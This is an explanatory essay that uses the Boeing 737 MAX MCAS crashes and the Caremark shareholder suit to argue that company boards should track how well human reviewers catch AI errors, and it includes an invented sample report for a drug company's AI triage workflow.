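The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing therefore added MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved a surface on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS was software with fixed rules, not machine learning, but the pilots were its human checkers because they had to notice and correct it if it acted wrongly.

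According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, MCAS acted only while the pilots flew by hand with the wing flaps retracted. It moved the tail surface to push the nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. The aircraft had a sensor on each side, but MCAS relied on only one.

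On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. Over about six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the pilots kept bringing it back up. They did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines flight read 59 degrees higher than the right one. That aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

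The Lion Air aircraft had shown the same fault on its previous flight, which landed safely. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how a third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches that cut the power to the tail surface. It may have helped that the third pilot was not also flying the aircraft. Afterwards, the captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not know what had saved the flight.

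### The assumption that pilots would catch the error

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and correct it immediately, so it rated the danger "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determined how much protection the design needed. The NTSB notes that the assumption about pilots was consistent with FAA guidance. According to the House committee, federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds.

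In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the automatic movement and found the result "catastrophic". The first such movement on the Lion Air flight lasted ten seconds, so a pilot that slow would have started to correct it only after it had finished. Boeing repeated the test result in at least six internal documents from 2015 to 2018. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared it with the FAA, airlines or pilots, though the rules did not require Boeing to do so.

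Boeing's safety tests also made the pilots' task easier than it would be in a real failure. Boeing moved the tail surface in the simulator as MCAS would have, but did not simulate a faulty sensor. In both accidents, the faulty sensor also triggered a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to decide which of several procedures to follow first. According to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019), the NTSB's chairman concluded that the pilots' reactions had not matched the assumptions behind the design.

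Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. In March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail surface at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

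The pilots also lacked a warning called AOA Disagree, which was supposed to appear when the two sensors gave different readings. It did not work on more than 80 percent of MAX aircraft because the software had tied it to an optional display. Boeing complained to its supplier in August 2017 but planned to wait until 2020 to correct the problem. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, but required it to work because it was part of the approved design.

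Boeing had a financial reason to keep pilot training short. Its contract with Southwest Airlines required it to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous model. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had options on another 191, so the price cuts would have totalled at least $200 million, or at least $391 million if Southwest used all its options.

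The pilots had the power to overrule MCAS, which is more than some office checkers have over their systems. But the design gave them little time to use it and poor evidence of what was wrong, and nobody had trained them on MCAS. The crashes also had causes other than design. For example, Lion Air had installed a refurbished sensor, and the Ethiopian captain had reportedly not trained on his airline's MAX simulator. The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, although they drew on Boeing's own documents and interviews with Boeing managers.

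### Information that did not reach the people in charge

Some Boeing employees check designs on behalf of the FAA. In 2015, one of them asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS, and in 2016, after a test flight, one raised concerns about faulty readings. Colleagues discounted the 2016 concerns, and the FAA did not hear of them. In an internal survey that year, 39 percent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

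The chief project engineer approved the 2016 redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He told the House committee that he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally worked for him. If even he did not have this information, Boeing's directors were unlikely to learn it from routine updates.

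Incident reports would not have helped either. The MAX carried passengers for 17 months before the first crash, so a board that looked only at accidents would have had no reason to worry during that time.

### Testing people under realistic conditions

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure if they assume pilots will respond immediately and correctly. It wanted the FAA to apply this to other airliners as well as the MAX, and to tell foreign regulators about it. It also asked the FAA to develop reliable ways to test assumptions about pilots, then write them into its rules. The last two recommendations were to set standards for aircraft systems that show pilots which action to take first, and to require that such systems be installed.

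The problem was known by 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and the aviation industry found no available method for estimating how likely people were to make mistakes with a particular design.

An office can make the same mistake as Boeing if it tests checkers with one obvious error on a quiet morning and uses the result to predict how they will do with a backlog and three other systems to deal with. It should first write down what it expects of its checkers, such as finding nine in ten errors within five minutes. It can then test them with their usual workload and with the other problems that would occur at the same time.

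Written instructions may not make up for a bad design. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that told pilots to cut power to the tail surface and leave it off. Recorded data suggest that the Ethiopian crew did cut power, but by then the nose was so low that they had to keep pulling on the controls. They apparently restored power shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

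### The shareholders' suit

Boeing's shareholders brought a derivative suit, which means they sued on the company's behalf and any compensation goes to the company, not to the victims' families. They relied on the Caremark duty, named after a 1996 case in Delaware, where many large American companies are legally based. Under this duty, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them about the company's central risks, and they must not ignore serious warnings from it.

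On 7 September 2021, a Delaware court allowed most of the claims against Boeing's directors to continue but dismissed those against its executives. *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson, explains that the shareholders had alleged enough specific facts to show that most of the directors faced "a substantial likelihood of liability". Fortune (2021) quotes the judge's view that the board had made no good-faith effort to establish "a board-level system to monitor and report on safety".

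The court decided only whether the case could go ahead and did not test the allegations at a trial. The parties then settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra. That is within the range of what Boeing stood to lose on its Southwest contract if the FAA had required simulator training. The settlement was a small part of the cost of the crashes. The judge noted that Boeing and its investors had lost billions of dollars in value.

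The duty is narrow. Mondaq (2021) quotes the judge as calling a claim for its breach "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" on which to win a case. Directors who make an honest effort to monitor a risk do not breach the duty merely because their system works badly. The duty also concerns risks central to the business. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* describes a 2019 case in which a court called food safety "mission critical", and later cases about a drug company's regulatory compliance and a car-parts company's financial reporting.

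None of these cases concerned AI, so they do not settle whether directors must monitor the people who check an AI system. The argument for such a duty would be strongest where those people protect against a central risk, for example if a drug company relied on them to find dangerous side effects, and much weaker where they check a tool that drafts internal emails.

The duty also tends to matter only after something has gone badly wrong. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, describe the decision as one of several that followed a "corporate trauma" over product safety. A company whose checkers miss half the machine's errors may face no lawsuit for years.

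A company's lawyers might worry that a report showing weak checking would help someone sue. Shareholders can demand certain company records under Delaware law, and a report that directors received and ignored could be damaging. But having no records is risky too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advises boards to document their oversight in a form they can show to shareholders. A board overseeing checkers would therefore record a poor result, what directors asked about it and what management did next.

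### What boards hear about AI

Advice to boards mostly concerns the AI system and the rules around it. Walker and Fallon Smith, writing in the accountancy body ACCA's magazine in March 2026, suggest that directors ask for measures of completeness, accuracy and timeliness. They also want a senior person to be responsible for each system and have the authority to switch it off. These requests are reasonable, but even when a system is accurate and a senior person is responsible for it, its checkers can still miss most of its errors.

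| What boards commonly hear | What they would also need to know |
|---|---|
| How accurate the AI is | What share of its errors people catch |
| Which systems the company uses | Which of them rely on a person to catch errors, and how many cases each person checks |
| How many incidents occurred | How many errors an independent audit found that nobody had reported |
| When the company approved each system | Whether the system still does the job it was approved for |
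| How much time and money AI saves | Who will be able to check its work in three years |

Walker and Fallon Smith partly address this by suggesting that directors ask how many decisions the AI makes each day, how many a person reviews, and what happens when there are more than people can review. They also suggest asking when a measure last showed a problem and how the company found out. A manager who has never seen a bad result may have an excellent system or a measure that cannot detect failure.

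Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for review by people who lack the practical ability to judge independently. They propose tracking average review time, the share of planted errors that reviewers find, and how often reviewers overrule the AI or refer a case to someone else. They warn that if reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be very good or the review may be a formality. Their paper is a perspective piece without new data and does not test whether these measures lead to better decisions.

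Boards are more likely to hear about staff cuts than about how many of the AI's errors checkers catch. In *How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI*, Henderson and Smith imagine a board that has just reviewed a proposal to cut more than a third of the company's junior workforce because AI can do the work. Both work for EY, which advises companies on AI. They interviewed 19 people who oversee investors' relations with companies, and just over half were concerned that losing on-the-job learning could reduce expertise in the long run.

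Henderson and Smith advise boards to set targets for developing, retaining and promoting junior staff. They also suggest having younger employees oversee "digital workers", with simulations and apprenticeships to develop their judgement. But the experiment with programmers suggests that juniors who only supervise AI may not learn to find its mistakes, so the simulations should include doing the work without AI.

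Their advice on executive pay also needs care. They recommend judging managers partly on the value they get from AI, and linking managers' pay to how well they combine AI with human skills. Boeing rewarded the chief project engineer on the MAX with stock options for keeping to the schedule. A board that pays managers for savings from AI should at least find out whether the savings came from giving checkers less time.

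### When a system's job changes after approval

Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI* (July 2026) argues that a company can keep its approvals and records in order while a system's role gradually changes. Staff may begin to treat a tool's advice as the decision. The company may use a program approved for summarising documents to rank or reject them. A routine update from the supplier may also change how the system behaves.

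Erpenbach proposes a "functional continuity review", a periodic check that an AI system still influences the same decision and carries the same risk as when the company approved it. The company could also reopen the approval after a significant update, a change of supplier or a connection to other software. The board should ask what the system now does and who relies on it, and record whether its role has changed.

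MCAS, which Erpenbach does not discuss, is a good example of the problem. The FAA agreed to remove it from the manual without knowing that Boeing had just made it more powerful. A rule requiring earlier decisions to be reviewed whenever MCAS was made more powerful might have led someone to ask again whether pilots needed to know about it.

Erpenbach argues for the proposal without data and does not define a significant update. A company with 40 AI systems that each change once a month would have 480 updates a year, far too many for a board to consider. Managers could instead repeat the test with planted errors after each update and tell the board if the results got worse. They should also tell the board whenever a system starts to influence a different decision or the company removes a later check, even if the software has not changed.

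### A one-page report on one workflow

In this invented example, a drug company uses AI to sort reports of side effects into serious and minor ones, and a reviewer checks every answer. The most important error is a serious reaction that the AI labels as minor, because the company may then investigate it too late. The error rates, planted errors and corrections below all concern this kind of mistake.

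Each reviewer has 300 hours per quarter for checking. Once a quarter, the reviewers also take a test in which they must recognise serious reactions without AI. The internal audit department plants the errors and re-examines 2,000 of the AI's answers.

| Measure for the quarter | A year ago | Now | Ask questions if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 18,000 | 27,000 | Volume grows faster than staff |
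| Reviewers | 12 | 9 | Experienced people leave |
| Reports per reviewer | 1,500 | 3,000 | It rises by more than a fifth |
| Average time available per report | 12 minutes | 6 minutes | It falls below 10 minutes |
| AI's error rate | 2.5% | 1.5% | It rises |
| Planted errors caught | 102 of 120 (85%) | 84 of 120 (70%) | It falls below 80% |
| False alarms on sound test reports | 5% | 5% | It rises above 10% |
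| AI answers that reviewers corrected | 2.4% | 1.2% | It is less than three-quarters of the AI's error rate |
| Test without AI, reviewers who learned the job before it | 90% | 89% (6 people) | It falls by 5 points |
| Test without AI, reviewers who learned the job with it | No such staff | 68% (3 people) | It is well below the other group's result |
| Changes to the system's role | None | Doctors no longer discuss reports rated minor at their weekly meeting | There is any change |
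| Trainee posts | 8 | 8, with a proposal to keep only 2 | There is any proposed cut |

If reviewers catch real errors as often as planted ones, they now miss about 122 a quarter, up from about 68 a year ago. The AI makes fewer errors than it did, 405 a quarter compared with 450, but reviewers miss 30 percent of them, up from 15 percent. A conventional report might show only that the AI's accuracy had risen from 97.5 to 98.5 percent and that a smaller team was handling 50 percent more work.

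Testing the reviewers without AI helps to explain why. Six score 89 percent and three score 68 percent, so the team averages 82 percent. With the AI and six minutes per report, the team catches only 70 percent of planted errors. If the two tests are equally difficult, lost skill does not explain the whole fall, and the reviewers are probably rushing or deferring to the AI. The company would need 18 reviewers to restore the old 12 minutes per report. Alternatively, it could decide which reports need less time and check that decision with an audit.

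The three newer reviewers also seem to need practice without AI, but three people are too few to prove that the way they learned the job caused their low score. They may have had less experience or been weaker candidates.

The share of the AI's answers that reviewers correct has halved, but most of the fall could be due to the AI's lower error rate, so this measure does not reach its warning level. A director who saw only the correction rate could easily be alarmed and draw the wrong conclusion.

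The change to the doctors' meeting removed a second chance to catch a serious reaction that the AI had classified as minor. Nobody changed the software, so this change would not show up in a list of software updates. The board should ask who decided that doctors no longer needed to see these reports, and whether that person knew that reviewers were missing more errors.

The proposed cut from eight trainee posts to two would save money straight away, but the company could run short of qualified reviewers once the current trainees had finished. If training takes two years, eight posts produce four new reviewers a year on average, and two posts produce one. Six of the original 12 reviewers left in the past year. The proposal should therefore include a forecast of how many reviewers the company will have in each of the next three years.

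Warning levels should allow for chance. With 120 planted errors a quarter, a team whose true catch rate is 85 percent will score below 80 percent in about one in 20 quarters. A team whose true rate has fallen to 70 percent will score below 80 percent about 99 percent of the time. Directors can treat a single low score as a reason to ask questions, not as proof that anyone has done badly. A missing figure should also lead to questions, since managers may stop measuring something when the results become awkward.

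### Whether this is the board's job

Directors need to know who catches the machine's errors, even if they consider staffing and review times matters for management. The Caremark duty already requires them to have a system for learning about central risks, and they cannot judge a proposal to cut trainee posts without this knowledge. They should still leave management to decide how many minutes a reviewer spends on a report.

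The board could limit these reports to the few systems whose failure might kill someone, cause widespread financial harm or threaten the company. It could ask management to mark every system in the AI inventory that is safe only if a person catches its errors, and then choose from that list itself. Boeing had not classified MCAS as critical to safety, so the board should also have internal audit look for systems that managers left out.

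The report should not come only from the managers whose work it describes. At Boeing, people raised concerns that were not passed on far enough, and the chief project engineer did not know basic facts about a design he approved. Internal audit could collect the figures and take them directly to the board's audit committee. One or two directors could also talk to checkers without their managers present, since a checker may notice a new kind of AI mistake before any measure shows it.

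### Whether managers could game the figures

A manager could plant easy errors or tell people to keep files open longer. The planted errors are harder to cheat on if audit staff choose them and keep them secret. The board should also avoid tying bonuses to any one figure.

Directors can detect some manipulation by comparing the correction rate with the AI's error rate. In the drug company's latest quarter, reviewers caught at most 80 percent of the AI's errors (1.2 ÷ 1.5), so a reported catch rate of 99 percent on planted errors would suggest that those errors were too easy to spot.

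This comparison needs a large audit. In a sample of 2,000 answers, an error rate of 1.5 percent means only 30 errors, and the true rate could be from about 1.0 to 2.1 percent. At 1.0 percent, the comparison sets no upper limit on the catch rate. If four quarterly audits together found 120 errors in 8,000 answers, the upper limit would be between about 67 and 97 percent. The comparison can therefore reveal an implausible result over a year but is of little use for a single quarter.

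Even honestly reported figures can lead to bad decisions. If a board reacts angrily whenever the catch rate falls, managers will learn to choose easy tests. Directors should expect some poor results and take more interest in how quickly the company responds to them.

### Whether there is any evidence that it works

No study cited here shows that companies catch more errors when their boards receive such a report. Some parts of it have been used elsewhere, such as the planted weapons in airport scans, but by people who supervise screeners directly. A board that meets a few times a year might receive the figures too late, or discuss them without acting on them.

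A company can try the idea cheaply on one workflow for a year. It could also fill in the page for the quarters before a past failure, using only what people knew at the time. If none of the warning levels would have prompted a question, the page is missing something.

A page like this for the MAX in late 2017 could have shown an assumed response time of four seconds next to a test result of more than ten. It could also have shown that a warning was not working on most aircraft and that pilots had no training on MCAS. Boeing had all of this information before the first crash. These facts are obvious ones to include in hindsight, but in 2017 someone would first have had to realise that the aircraft's safety depended on how quickly pilots could correct MCAS.
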